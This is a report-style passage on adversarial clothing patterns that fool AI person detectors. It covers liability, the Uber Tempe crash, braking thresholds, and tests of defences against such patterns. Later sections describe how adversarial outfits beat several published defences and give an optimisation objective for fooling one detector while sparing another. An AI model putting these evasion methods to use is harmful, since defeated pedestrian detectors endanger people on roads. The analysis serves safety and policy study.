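Soldiers may also wear patterns that confuse an enemy's AI, and civilians may die as a result. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, asks whether the army that uses the AI weapon or the opponent who fools it is responsible. The law of war generally permits deception. If a trick makes a weapon miss its target, the side that fired it normally remains responsible for protecting civilians.

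Kwik would shift the attacker's duties to the person who made the pattern if they intended the violence or could reasonably have foreseen it, for example if the pattern makes a weapon mistake handbags for rifles near a busy market. The Oslo Manual, a set of rules written by international experts, generally shifts those duties only when the person intends or knowingly directs the violence. Kwik goes further because even a careful army may be unable to notice an imperceptible pattern in time. The army must still monitor its weapons and guard against tricks it can foresee and identify.

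In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare*, Kwik doesn't normally treat a pattern that merely hides a soldier as an attack, because a weapon doesn't shoot someone it fails to detect. The "stealth T-shirts" Kwik uses as an illustration hide people in this way. But a car that fails to detect someone may hit them. The shopper's shirt is therefore closest to a pattern that makes a weapon err at random, which Kwik would judge by how foreseeable the harm was.

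Under that test, a shopper may be responsible if they knew about the risk, but not if they didn't. The designer is further from the harm, like someone who poisons a weapon's training data a month before anyone uses the weapon. The car maker keeps most of its responsibility because it can easily foresee that people will wear published patterns, and a brightly patterned shirt is easy for people to see.

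Kwik's standard is what someone could reasonably foresee, so it doesn't excuse people who deliberately avoid finding out what their clothes do. A harder objection to answer is that it may seem unfair to judge a shopper by rules written for soldiers, who have trained for combat and accept special duties towards civilians. That difference may justify asking less of the shopper than of a soldier, but at least as much of the company that sends the machine onto a public street as of a soldier.

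#### A duty to stay readable

A government could require people to dress so that cars can detect them. Laws already require cyclists to use lights at night, and since 2014 Poland has required pedestrians to wear something reflective on dark roads outside built-up areas, with some exceptions. Driverless cars might seem to justify a similar small duty.

A reflector is cheap, though, and anyone can check with a torch that it works. A person required to be detectable by cars would need to satisfy dozens of secret models that change with every update, so a coat that met the rule one day could break it the next. The duty would also be hardest on people whose appearance is already unusual for a detector, such as someone in a carnival costume or a wheelchair. Pedestrians never agreed to this arrangement, and most of them don't profit from the cars. Poland's rule could even put pedestrians at greater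 risk from cars that respond badly to reflective strips.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It would only forbid people from walking in the road in clothing they know is likely to stop cars from detecting them. Nobody would have to choose clothes to help cars detect them, and a worker in a reflective jacket or a child in a costume would not be blamed. But city dwellers can hardly go anywhere without crossing a road, so the duty would come close to banning such clothing for anyone who knows its effect.

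The evidence needed to judge whether that is too great a burden doesn't exist yet. If a track test showed that a particular shirt reliably stopped common cars from braking, it would be reasonable to ask its wearer to put on a jacket at the kerb. Until then, it seems better to reduce the compensation of people who knowingly took the risk, and hold them liable to any bystander they hurt, than to create a new offence.

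## How should a safety system treat a person or object it cannot classify?

A car should slow down for any solid object it is likely to hit, even if its software can't tell what the object is. Recognising a person still helps, because people, unlike lampposts, can move, and a collision does them far more harm. But a car that brakes only for things it recognises will fail to brake whenever something prevents recognition, as a patterned shirt or many other things could.

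A car that braked for everything it couldn't identify would be almost undrivable, because it would stop for drifting plastic bags and steam from drains. Designers have to weigh the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of a needless stop. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, partly because its software designers had got this balance wrong.

### The crash in Tempe

The car was driving itself through Tempe on the night of 18 March when it hit Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what its software had done.

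The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software reported no sensor failures. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
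| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software used an object's label and earlier positions to predict where it would go. For example, it generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was already directly in the car's path.

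A car shouldn't hit a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, so the software didn't need to decide which of these Herzberg was. If it had kept her earlier positions, it could have estimated her speed and direction without classifying her. The car was about 48 metres away 2.6 seconds before the impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking.

Another rule made the crash worse. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, so when the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It didn't alert the driver when this delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software only slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

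The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. By a rough estimate, full braking from 1.2 seconds before the impact would have slowed it to about 15 mph, allowing 0.2 seconds for the brakes to engage.

The software wasn't the only cause. The safety driver looked down about six seconds before the impact and didn't look up until about one second before it. The car's built-in Volvo collision-avoidance system was off, as it was designed to be during Uber's tests. The NTSB also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers and its safety culture.

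Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own estimate, but it is plausible because the radar had already detected Herzberg by then.

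A patterned shirt could put its wearer in a position similar to Herzberg's before the crash, although nobody suggests that her clothes confused the car. If a car has lidar, the shirt may stop the camera from recognising a person while the lidar still detects a solid shape. The wearer then becomes an unknown object, and the car's response depends on its rules for such objects. Under Uber's 2018 rules, the software would have treated a wearer stepping off the kerb as stationary until they were in the car's lane.

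### How sure must a car be before it brakes?

Let *p* be the chance that the car will hit something it shouldn't if it carries on. *C*<sub>hit</sub> is the cost of that collision and *C*<sub>false</sub> is the cost of stopping for nothing. Braking is the better choice when

$$p\,C_{\text{hit}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$$

The two sides are equal at the threshold

$$p^{*}=\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{hit}}}$$

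If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold *p*\* is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The car should brake even if there is a 99.8% chance that nothing is wrong.

This assumes that braking always prevents the collision. If it does so only half the time, the threshold doubles to about 0.2%. A gentler response has a lower threshold because it does less harm when it is unnecessary. Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h delays the car by a few seconds, but it shortens the braking distance from 7.7 metres to 4.3 at the hard braking rate used earlier for the shopper. When the classification is uncertain, a car can therefore slow a little early and decide later whether to stop, which Uber's software didn't do for Herzberg.

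The formula doesn't require the car to name the object. Suppose the software gives an object in the road a 30% chance of being a person, 30% of being a bicycle, 30% of being a vehicle and 10% of being a plastic bag. If each label needs a score of 50%, the software reports nothing, although there is a 90% chance that the object is something the car must not hit. The software should add together the chances of everything worth braking for before it applies a threshold. The label can still affect *C*<sub>hit</sub>, since hitting a person is worse than hitting a parked car.

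#### Why a detector's score is not *p*

A detector's score isn't a true probability, so an engineer can't simply set the detector's threshold to 0.001. The engineer first has to calibrate the scores by collecting many boxes with similar scores and counting how many contain a person. If 60% of the boxes that scored around 0.3 contain a person, a score of 0.3 should count as a 60% probability.

Calibration is hardest at the very low scores that matter most here. If one box in 1,000 contains a person, a sample of 10,000 boxes will contain about ten people, and chance could easily make the count seven or thirteen. The calibration also applies only to scenes like those in the sample. A score of 0.01 might mean a 0.1% chance of a person on ordinary streets, but an adversarial pattern can give the same score to someone in plain view. Better calibration on ordinary pictures doesn't fix this, because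 the pattern lowers the score without making a person's presence less likely.

#### The cost of needless braking

If a car braked whenever the estimated chance of a collision reached 0.1%, it would brake needlessly up to 999 times for each collision it correctly predicted. Even if a system wrongly detected an emergency in only one of every 100,000 seconds of driving, a car driven for an hour a day would brake needlessly about 13 times a year.

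Sudden braking can cause a crash with the vehicle behind. It also makes drivers distrust the system, and a driver who switches it off loses its protection in every situation. *C*<sub>false</sub> should include this loss. If that makes *C*<sub>false</sub> 20 times as large as first assumed, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 2%.

Drivers call false activations of automatic braking "phantom braking". In 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), required better automatic braking on new cars. Boigon (2024), in *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say*, reported the carmakers' objection that the rule would make the problem worse. NHTSA was already investigating false activations at the time. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, quote the head of the carmakers' trade group saying the rule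 will "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

Carmakers have a financial interest in a weaker rule, but the objection has some merit, and NHTSA itself is now asking for data on needless braking. That problem has to be weighed against the rule's large benefits. Harris and colleagues report the agency's estimate that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

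### Detecting obstacles without naming them

The best way to reduce both kinds of error is to get better evidence that something solid is in the way. Lidar is well suited to this because a printed pattern doesn't change the wearer's shape, but fewer of its pulses hit a person who is farther away. If a lidar sends out a pulse every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 0.4 degrees vertically, about 340 pulses will hit an adult 10 metres away, but only about 14 will hit the same adult at 50 metres, and fewer will hit a child.

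Radar works in the dark and measures speed directly, but it reflects strongly off metal that a car can safely drive over. The US braking standard, published in the government's online regulations (eCFR), lists a steel trench plate among the test objects. Road crews lay these plates over holes, and a car has to cross one without braking hard. So besides detecting a solid object, the car has to determine whether it is high enough to hit.

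#### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the chance that each cell contains something solid. It doesn't need a list of object types, so it can respond to a fallen tree or a person in a carnival costume even if nobody trained it on either. After each sensor reading, the software updates the odds for a cell:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{P(\text{reading if occupied})}{P(\text{reading if empty})}$$

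Suppose a cell starts with a 1% chance of being occupied, then gets four lidar readings that are each four times as likely if something is there as if nothing is. The chance rises to 72%. If a fifth reading is half as likely with something there as without, the chance drops to 56%, so a miss weakens the earlier evidence but doesn't erase it. By contrast, the tracker in Wang, Luo and colleagues' simulation had to detect a person in four consecutive frames before it accepted that they were there.

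The multiplication assumes that errors in the readings are independent, but a patterned shirt can cause the same error in frame after frame. If the camera misses the shopper in ten frames in a row and the software each time halves the odds that someone is there, those odds fall by a factor of 1,024. The software then treats the space as almost certainly empty because it counted one mistake ten times. A designer can prevent this by giving the camera's failure to detect a person very little weight when lidar shows something person-sized.

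Some cars use a neural network to estimate from camera images alone which parts of the space around them are occupied. This helps with unfamiliar objects, but somebody could compute a pattern to fool that network, as they can for a person detector. Large textures already fool stereo cameras in a similar way, by making an obstacle blend into its background.

#### What the name still adds

An occupancy grid can't easily distinguish a person waiting at the kerb from a post. Someone standing 1.5 metres from the car's path can step into it in about a second, and at 40 km/h the car covers 11 metres in that time. A careful driver slows down for a child at the kerb but not for a post, and a car has to classify them to slow down only for the child.

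The cautious rule is to assume that any unknown object of roughly human size might start walking. Applied everywhere, this rule would make cars crawl past every bin and signpost. Uber's car carried a detailed map of its route that included fixed objects such as buildings, and a car with a similar map of posts and bins could apply the rule only to objects that aren't on the map. This wouldn't work well on unmapped roads, and cars would sometimes slow down needlessly on bin collection days.

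Tracking also helps once something moves. A system can roughly estimate an object's speed and direction from two positions a moment apart without classifying it, and more positions improve the estimate. But tracking can't begin until some sensor detects the object, so a camera-only car can't track the shopper if it never detects them.

### Making the camera harder to fool

Many cars rely mainly on cameras, so researchers have also tried to protect the person detector itself. These defences have often looked stronger than they were because researchers tested them against patterns whose designers didn't know about the defence. A fair test lets the attacker study the defence and design a new pattern to beat it.

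#### One outfit against nine defences

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported tests of one shirt and pair of trousers against nine published defences. They optimised the clothing's pattern against three versions of the Faster R-CNN detector together, the ordinary one and two with defences. They then filmed two people turning in circles and counted how often the detector missed them.

| What the defence does | Number of methods | How often the detector missed the wearer |
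|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 96% |
| Trains the detector on altered images | 1 | 65% |
| Adds a specially computed border to the image | 1 | 81% |
| Smooths or covers areas with unusually busy detail | 3 | 70%, 83% and 88% |
| Limits unusually strong signals inside the network | 2 | 95% and 98% |
| Uses a second model to find and remove patches | 2 | 96% and 96% |

From the front, the clothes succeeded more than 80% of the time whichever defence the detector used. They did worse from the side, where the camera sees less cloth. The pattern also beat seven defences that the team hadn't included when computing it, so a designer doesn't need to know exactly which defence a car has.

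The two methods that look for patches gave the same results as the undefended detector against all four outfits in the study. They apparently failed to detect the patterns, probably because their developers had prepared them for a small square on a person rather than a whole outfit. Size also mattered for one of the methods that limit strong signals. In digital tests, it worked against a patch of the usual size but gave no benefit against one that was 1.5 times as wide and designed to beat it.

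The test covered only detectors, not cars. Its percentages are consistent with a sample of only 128 frames per outfit, and both wearers were young adults at least 178 centimetres tall. Even so, a car shouldn't rely solely on a defence that fails this badly on a person four metres away.

Training on altered images did best of the nine. A carmaker could also train on pictures of people in patterned clothing, but the benefit would last only until someone computed a new pattern to beat the retrained detector. The detector this study trained on altered images was also worse at detecting small objects, a serious drawback for a car because a distant pedestrian is small in the image.

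#### Looking for unusual contrast

In April 2026, some of the same researchers published a defence based on the strong contrast in adversarial patterns. Zhang and colleagues convert the picture to greyscale and divide it into blocks of two by two pixels. If the brightness values are *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, one measure of contrast is

$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c)$$

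Plain cloth gives zero and a fine checkerboard gives a high value. Two similar formulas measure horizontal and vertical changes. The program then shrinks the picture by half and repeats the measurements to find coarser patterns too. It blurs any area where the combined contrast is above a threshold, then passes the picture to a detector hardened by training on altered images. Blurring somebody's shirt does little harm because a detector can still use the outline of the body.

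An attacker could try a low-contrast pattern to avoid the blurring. Zhang and colleagues expect the hardened detector to resist such a pattern, since its training covered faint changes. They tested this by attacking their own defence in three ways: by optimising a pattern against the whole system, by penalising contrast during the search, and by limiting the pattern to a narrow range of brightness. Here are the average-precision scores for Faster R-CNN, using the most damaging of the attacks they tried:

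| Pattern, pasted or rendered digitally | Hardened detector alone | With the contrast filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 96.1 |
| Patch on cardboard | 55.5 | 88.0 |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 9.6 | 62.0 |
| Texture over the whole outfit | 29.1 | 70.1 |
| Camouflage over the whole outfit | 39.6 | 54.6 |

The average across the four patterns was 68.7, compared with 47.0 for the best earlier defence. This is a large improvement against an attacker who knows how the defence works. But a score of 54.6 for camouflage means the detector still misses many people or raises many false alarms. On another detector, FCOS, the camouflage score was only 31.8.

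The team also tried the defence on film of people wearing real adversarial clothes, and it scored 100 on both outfits. The designers of those clothes had made them to fool an ordinary detector and did not know about the defence. The hardened detector scored 99 and 100 on the same film without the filter, so the result is weak evidence of what the filter adds. The team did not test printed clothes made by someone who knows about the filter. That test matters because the hardened detector did far worse in the 2025 study against clothes designed with it in mind.

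The mathematical argument for the defence also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that a faint change to a picture always produces weak contrast between neighbouring pixels. But a strong change can also produce almost no contrast if it alters brightness smoothly over a broad area. Their attacks didn't defeat the defence this way, which is encouraging, but other attacks might.

The full filter increased the time per picture from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds on a graphics card. A car at 40 km/h travels about 40 centimetres in the extra time, which seems acceptable if the filter works.

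#### Defences with a guarantee

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that, under stated conditions, no pattern below a certain size can hide an object. One approach makes copies of the picture, covers a different part of each, and runs the detector on all of them. If one copy has the whole pattern covered and the detector still finds the person from what remains, no pattern in that area can hide the person.

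The proof is much less useful against clothes than against a small patch. A cover large enough to hide a patterned shirt and trousers leaves little more than a head, hands and shoes, and the detector may not recognise a person from those. Running the detector on 36 versions of the picture, at 22.5 milliseconds each, would take 0.8 seconds on a single processor, and a car at 40 km/h travels 9 metres in that time. Covering parts of the picture may also cause more false alarms, because the system has to accept a box that appears in only one version.

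#### Treating the pattern as a warning

A car could also treat an adversarial pattern as evidence that somebody may be there. People have little reason to put a print that suppresses a person score on most objects, so finding one should raise *p*. If lidar also shows an upright shape about 1.7 metres tall, there is good reason for the car to slow down even though its person detector has found nobody.

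The pattern alone doesn't justify hard braking. The contrast filter sometimes blurs ordinary T-shirts, and a poster or a shop window might set it off too. These false alarms do little harm when the software only blurs the area, but if the car braked each time, they would be a nuisance, and a prankster could stop traffic by sticking a printed pattern to a lamppost. Some patterns would also go unnoticed, as the two patch-finding methods showed.

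For a car with lidar, the most promising combination is an occupancy grid that can trigger braking by itself, with the hardened detector and the pattern warning as extra evidence. No study described here has tested that combination in a real car against a person-sized target in adversarial clothing.

### What the rules require

Under existing rules, carmakers should already consider unusual situations, but the braking tests use ordinary clothes. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing in a car has broken but its design can't handle a situation. Engineers who follow it look for "triggering conditions", features of a scene that set off dangerous behaviour. Reflective workwear is a clear example, based on the IIHS and ADAC tests.

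The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road while using a system that needs supervision. A patterned shirt is better treated as a triggering condition than as misuse, because its wearer isn't using the car. A separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks. The same shirt could therefore be a safety or a security problem, depending on whether its wearer wants privacy or wants to cause a crash, so a carmaker needs to make sure that its safety and security teams don't each leave the problem to the other. Both standards are voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires them.

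#### Braking tests and what the dummies wear

IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have now fitted automatic braking to nearly all new American vehicles up to 10,000 pounds under a voluntary agreement. NHTSA's 2024 rule, FMVSS 127, sets a higher performance standard. Harris and colleagues explain that it requires cars to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and to brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph.

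Most manufacturers must comply with the automatic emergency braking rule by 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, as announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite that title, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. NHTSA says early tests found that 2025 models still struggle to avoid collisions consistently at high speed and in low light.

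*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the proposal "an unnecessary delay." Extra time would be easier to defend if NHTSA used it to add more varied clothing to the tests.

The US rules define an adult test dummy by its appearance and how it reflects radar, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations. They also incorporate ISO 19206-2, the international standard for pedestrian dummies, according to a NIST database. Dummies of this type, which Euro NCAP also uses, normally wear the same black top and blue trousers as in the IIHS rating test. AAA, the American motoring club, has compared a dummy in ordinary non-reflective clothing with one in the fluorescent, reflective clothing road workers wear.

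Standard clothes make tests repeatable and comparisons between cars fair, but they give manufacturers little reason to check other clothing. Adding one adversarial outfit to the tests wouldn't solve this for long, because every carmaker would soon train its software on that print. A rating programme could instead generate new patterns each year to fool several detectors, keep them secret until the test, and include random prints of similar colours for comparison. It should also count needless stops, since a car could pass every pedestrian test by braking for everything.

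#### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses adversarial patterns more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against poisoned training data and "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to a car's braking system, even though a failure could kill someone. Each car model needs official approval before sale, known as type approval, and the Act leaves cars mainly to the rules for that approval. The European Commission has to take Article 15 into account when it writes new type-approval rules for AI safety components. Until it does, a carmaker has no direct duty under that article to test its pedestrian detector on patterned clothes. Its duties come from vehicle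 law, which already requires automatic braking for pedestrians.

The Act lists remote face-recognition systems as high-risk, so Article 15 covers them directly. Under the original timetable, it would apply to them from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027. As written, the Act gives makers of face-recognition cameras a more explicit duty to make their products resist adversarial patterns than it gives makers of cars that must brake for people wearing those patterns.

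## Can safety systems be made robust without strengthening surveillance?

Safety systems can be made only partly robust without strengthening surveillance. Adding lidar to a car helps it detect people without improving street cameras. But the usual fix, retraining the person detector, helps both, because anyone can put the improved detector into a police camera.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make object detectors harder to fool, and gives both autonomous driving and video surveillance as reasons to do so. During training, a program places a patch at random on each object in a photograph. It keeps the half of the patch where changes most affect the detector's error, and colours that half to confuse the detector as much as possible. It also adds faint noise across the whole picture. The detector learns to find the objects despite the patches and noise.

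A Faster R-CNN detector trained this way reached an average precision of 60.2 against Hu and colleagues' repeating texture, 29.7 points higher than the best earlier defence. The code is public, and the training photographs show everyday scenes, so the result is not specific to cars.

Hardening a detector can remove the protection that people bought. The loss needn't be permanent, because designers can try to compute new patterns that fool the hardened detector, and Zhang and colleagues got past several defences with a single set of clothes. But the wearer has to buy the new clothes, and the designer needs a model similar to the detector.

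A partial fix may help surveillance more than safety. Suppose, for illustration, that a hardened detector finds the wearer in 35% of frames, and that frames are independent. In ten seconds of video at 25 frames a second, a street camera would detect the wearer about 88 times, more than enough to log them. A car with the Apollo tracker settings needs four detections in a row. Approaching at 40 km/h, it would get those four detections between 40 and 10 metres from the wearer only about 40% of the time.

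### Who gains from the repair?

Albert, Schneier and two colleagues argue that defending a machine-learning system is a political act because it determines who can resist the system. They quote a 2019 announcement by DARPA, the US military's research agency: "We must ensure ML is safe and incapable of being deceived". They ask whom it should be safe from and who is deceiving it. The people trying to deceive a face-recognition system may be protesters.

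In one hypothetical scenario, a government uses face recognition against a peaceful protest. The protesters put on masks, so the government buys software that can recognise covered faces. When they switch to adversarial clothing, the government hardens its models with a free toolkit. When they try printed glasses, it stops using faces and identifies people by their irises or their walk. Each defence leads to more intrusive surveillance than the last, but each also responds to a new evasion tool, so the scenario is as much a warning about relying on clothing as about hardening models.

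The opposing view is that a company must fix a known flaw in a safety system, no matter who else benefits. A carmaker would fix faulty brakes even though some criminals drive. The people a weak detector endangers include children and road workers who never chose to fool it. And leaving it weak protects privacy only if surveillance companies leave their own detectors weak too, when they have reasons to improve them and free code to do it with.

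That argument seems decisive for a carmaker, but less so for a supplier that sells detectors to both carmakers and police forces, because the supplier can choose its customers. Albert and colleagues' recommendations are mostly about that choice. They want vendors to turn away governments with poor human-rights records and to refuse to harden a system for a client who would use it against protesters. They don't recommend leaving a car's detector weak, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to.

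The recommendations are also voluntary, and the paper admits that voluntary rules have done little to restrain abusive uses of spyware. They can't recall code that researchers have already published. Albert and colleagues' suggestion that products log attacks could even backfire, because a street camera's log would show when and where people wore adversarial clothing. Similarly, a pattern alarm that makes a car slow down would pick out the wearers if it were used in a police camera.

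### Detecting people without identifying or recording them

A braking system needs data on where someone is and how they are moving, but it doesn't need their name or video from ten minutes ago. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, makes a similar point about robotaxi passengers in Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026). "I would immediately challenge the notion that people have to be monitored," he says. He says privacy-preserving technology exists and companies could install it, but he doesn't name a car that works this way or a test of one.

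Lidar and radar can already measure a person's position without taking a picture of their face, and a car's computer can analyse a camera frame and then delete it. But a complete system that brakes well and can be shown to keep no footage still seems to be only a proposal. The great advantage of this approach is that a better lidar, or an occupancy grid that makes the car brake for any solid shape, would improve safety without improving a street camera that has only a lens. Cars that rely on cameras alone would need new hardware to use it.

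Deleting footage also makes safety failures harder to investigate. Investigators reconstructed the Tempe crash from the car's data, and the injured shopper in Berlin would need recorded images to show what went wrong. As a compromise, carmakers could overwrite the video every 30 seconds and save it only after a collision or hard braking. But that would lose some of the most useful cases. If a car fails to detect someone in a patterned shirt and passes safely by luck, the video is overwritten and the carmaker never learns that its detector failed.

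Pedestrians also can't tell what a passing car keeps. They would have to trust the company, or a regulator that inspects it.

### Fooling the camera and sparing the car

A pattern could in principle fool one model while another still reads it correctly. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Friend-safe evasion attack*, had a battlefield in mind, where an army wants to deceive the enemy's software but not its own. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) gives the objective for a later version of the idea, made for faces:

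$$L_T=L_{\text{friend}}+L_{\text{enemy}}+L_{\text{distortion}}$$

A program keeps adjusting the picture to make the total of three terms as small as possible. The first term is large when the friendly model gets the face wrong, the second is large when the enemy model gets it right, and the third grows with the visible change to the picture.

Kwon and colleagues report that the enemy model was always wrong and the friendly model always right, but they used handwritten digits and tiny pictures in ten categories. *Face Friend-Safe Adversarial Example on Face Recognition System* (2019) reports that, with real faces, the method fooled the enemy model 92.2% of the time and the friendly model was right 91.4% of the time. These were digital images, and none of this work tested a printed garment.

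For a shirt, the same idea would change the optimisation at the start of this report to something like

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{I,t}\Big[s_{\text{camera}}+\lambda\,\max(0,\ \tau-s_{\text{car}})\Big]$$

Here *s*<sub>camera</sub> and *s*<sub>car</sub> are the highest person scores that the two models give the wearer in the altered photograph. The number *τ* is a score at which the car reliably detects people, and *λ* sets how heavily the search penalises car scores below *τ*. While the car's score stays above *τ*, the second part is zero and the search only has to lower the camera's score. If a colour change pushes the car's score below *τ*, the penalty steers the search away from that change.

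The designer therefore has to run both models to find changes that fool the camera but not the car. Chai, Testa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Only My Model On My Data* that Kwon's method requires access to the inner workings of both models, which must share the same structure. A trial-and-error search like Swearingen's needs only the models' scores, but it still has to query the car's model many times, which carmakers don't normally allow.

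Chai and colleagues' own method needs only the friendly model. It distorts the features that the model extracts from a picture while preserving its final answer, and the distortion is meant to confuse other models too. On everyday photographs, the friendly model stayed 100% accurate, while the average accuracy of the others fell from 100% to 12%. The method also worked against object detectors. Faster R-CNN's score on the altered pictures was 3% to 6% of its score on the untouched ones.

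On a road, this is the opposite of what the shopper needs, which is to fool a few cameras and still be detected by every passing car. A shirt made by this method might leave its wearer visible to one brand of car and hidden from all the others. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separates models even more sharply, with the authorised model at 80.2% accuracy and the rest near 0.1%, but its method is meant for protecting files rather than printing on cloth, and people can't make out the resulting pictures.

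If the street camera and the car run the same model, they give the shirt the same score in the same picture. Better mathematics can't change that, and only a difference in their thresholds could let one detect the wearer and the other not. A surveillance company that learned which detector a shirt doesn't fool could also switch to that detector.

Swearingen, by contrast, is searching for one pattern that fools many models, and the more models a pattern fools, the more likely it is to fool a car's. His system already scores patterns against several detectors, so it could also reject any pattern that hides people from a detector trained on driving scenes. That would be much easier than obtaining a carmaker's model to test against, but less reliable.

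### Hiding the face and leaving the body alone

Of the four approaches, this is the only one with products already on sale and some evidence that they work. When the Mozilla Foundation's reviewer wore Reflectacles, the infrared-blocking glasses, an iPhone failed to recognise its owner and a colleague's Windows login also failed, but a home security camera still reported a human. A pedestrian needs the same combination, to be detected as a person without being identified, but the test involved at most two people and did not include a car.

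Shoppers can't tell from the words "face recognition" whether a garment hides only the face or the whole body from AI. The Record's *Facial recognition’s latest foe* reports a success rate of about 60% for Cap_able's knitwear, but that was against YOLO, whose standard versions detect whole people. A garment sold to defeat face recognition may therefore work by hiding the body, which a car's safety system must detect.

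Hiding only the face leaves some privacy unprotected. Cameras can still count the wearer, and software can follow them down a street by their clothes or walk. Unusual glasses may make them easier to follow. Anyone who covers much of their face also has to consider mask laws.

Some wearers mainly want to protest, and a shirt that only looks adversarial can do that while leaving them visible to cars. Smart describes the Dazzle Club, whose members walk through London in make-up designed to confuse face recognition, and says the real purpose is to object to police use of the technology. A critic whom Schneier quotes doubts that the clothes on sale work, but still values them as "a visible sign of resistance".

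### Testing the clothes and labelling them

Sellers could test each garment against braking systems and print the result on the label. None of the makers described here reports doing this. Swearingen used 11 models for testing, but hamradio.my doesn't describe any of them as one used in cars.

A convincing test would take many runs. If a car stops for the garment in all of *n* runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that a shirt defeats a particular car less than 1% of the time would take about 300 runs without a failure, and those would cover only one kind of light. IIHS did about 50 runs per car in its whole study of reflective clothing. A software update could also make the result out of date.

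For a cheaper test, the seller could try patterns on publicly available driving detectors, discard any that hide people, and then hire a track for ten or twenty runs comparing the shirt with plain clothes. This would catch a shirt that usually kept a car from braking, but miss a small increase in risk.

Testing the patterns against safety systems is impractical if every buyer gets a different one, as Swearingen's buyers do. Selling everyone the same print would make testing practical, but it would also give camera companies a single pattern to train their systems on.

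Secrecy creates a similar conflict. Because Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns from camera companies, carmakers can't build defences against them either. He could give the patterns in confidence to an organisation such as IIHS, which would test cars and publish the results without the designs. A carmaker whose car failed would know it had a problem, but would find it harder to fix without seeing the pattern.

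A label reading "Not tested near traffic" is honest and costs almost nothing to add. A list of the cars that failed the test would help buyers more, but people with bad intentions could use it to choose which cars to step in front of. A seller who has run the test can also no longer claim in court that the danger was unforeseeable, so a cautious company has a reason not to test unless the law requires it.

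### When the car is also a camera

All four proposals treat the car as harmless to privacy, but Waymo's robotaxis have up to 29 cameras, and police have used their footage. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* reports that in April 2025, the Los Angeles police published a Waymo's footage of another car hitting a pedestrian while they were looking for the driver, who had fled. EVwire says that police now routinely obtain footage from Waymos and Teslas.

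Waymo says it will challenge, limit or reject police requests that lack a warrant or similar legal backing, according to Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops*. That policy doesn't cover what the company chooses to report itself. In July 2026, Waymo called the police about two 15-year-old passengers in San Mateo, California, who were allegedly drinking and firing a toy gun from the window. FindLaw says an employee watching the live camera feeds made the call.

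Reports conflict on whether police have used robotaxi footage to investigate protests. Gizmodo says they have, always with a warrant or subpoena. Michigan Public says there is no evidence that they did so after the 2025 protests in Los Angeles, where demonstrators vandalised Waymos. Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user data in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some data in more than 80% of cases, but these figures cover all its services and don't show how many requests concerned Waymo.

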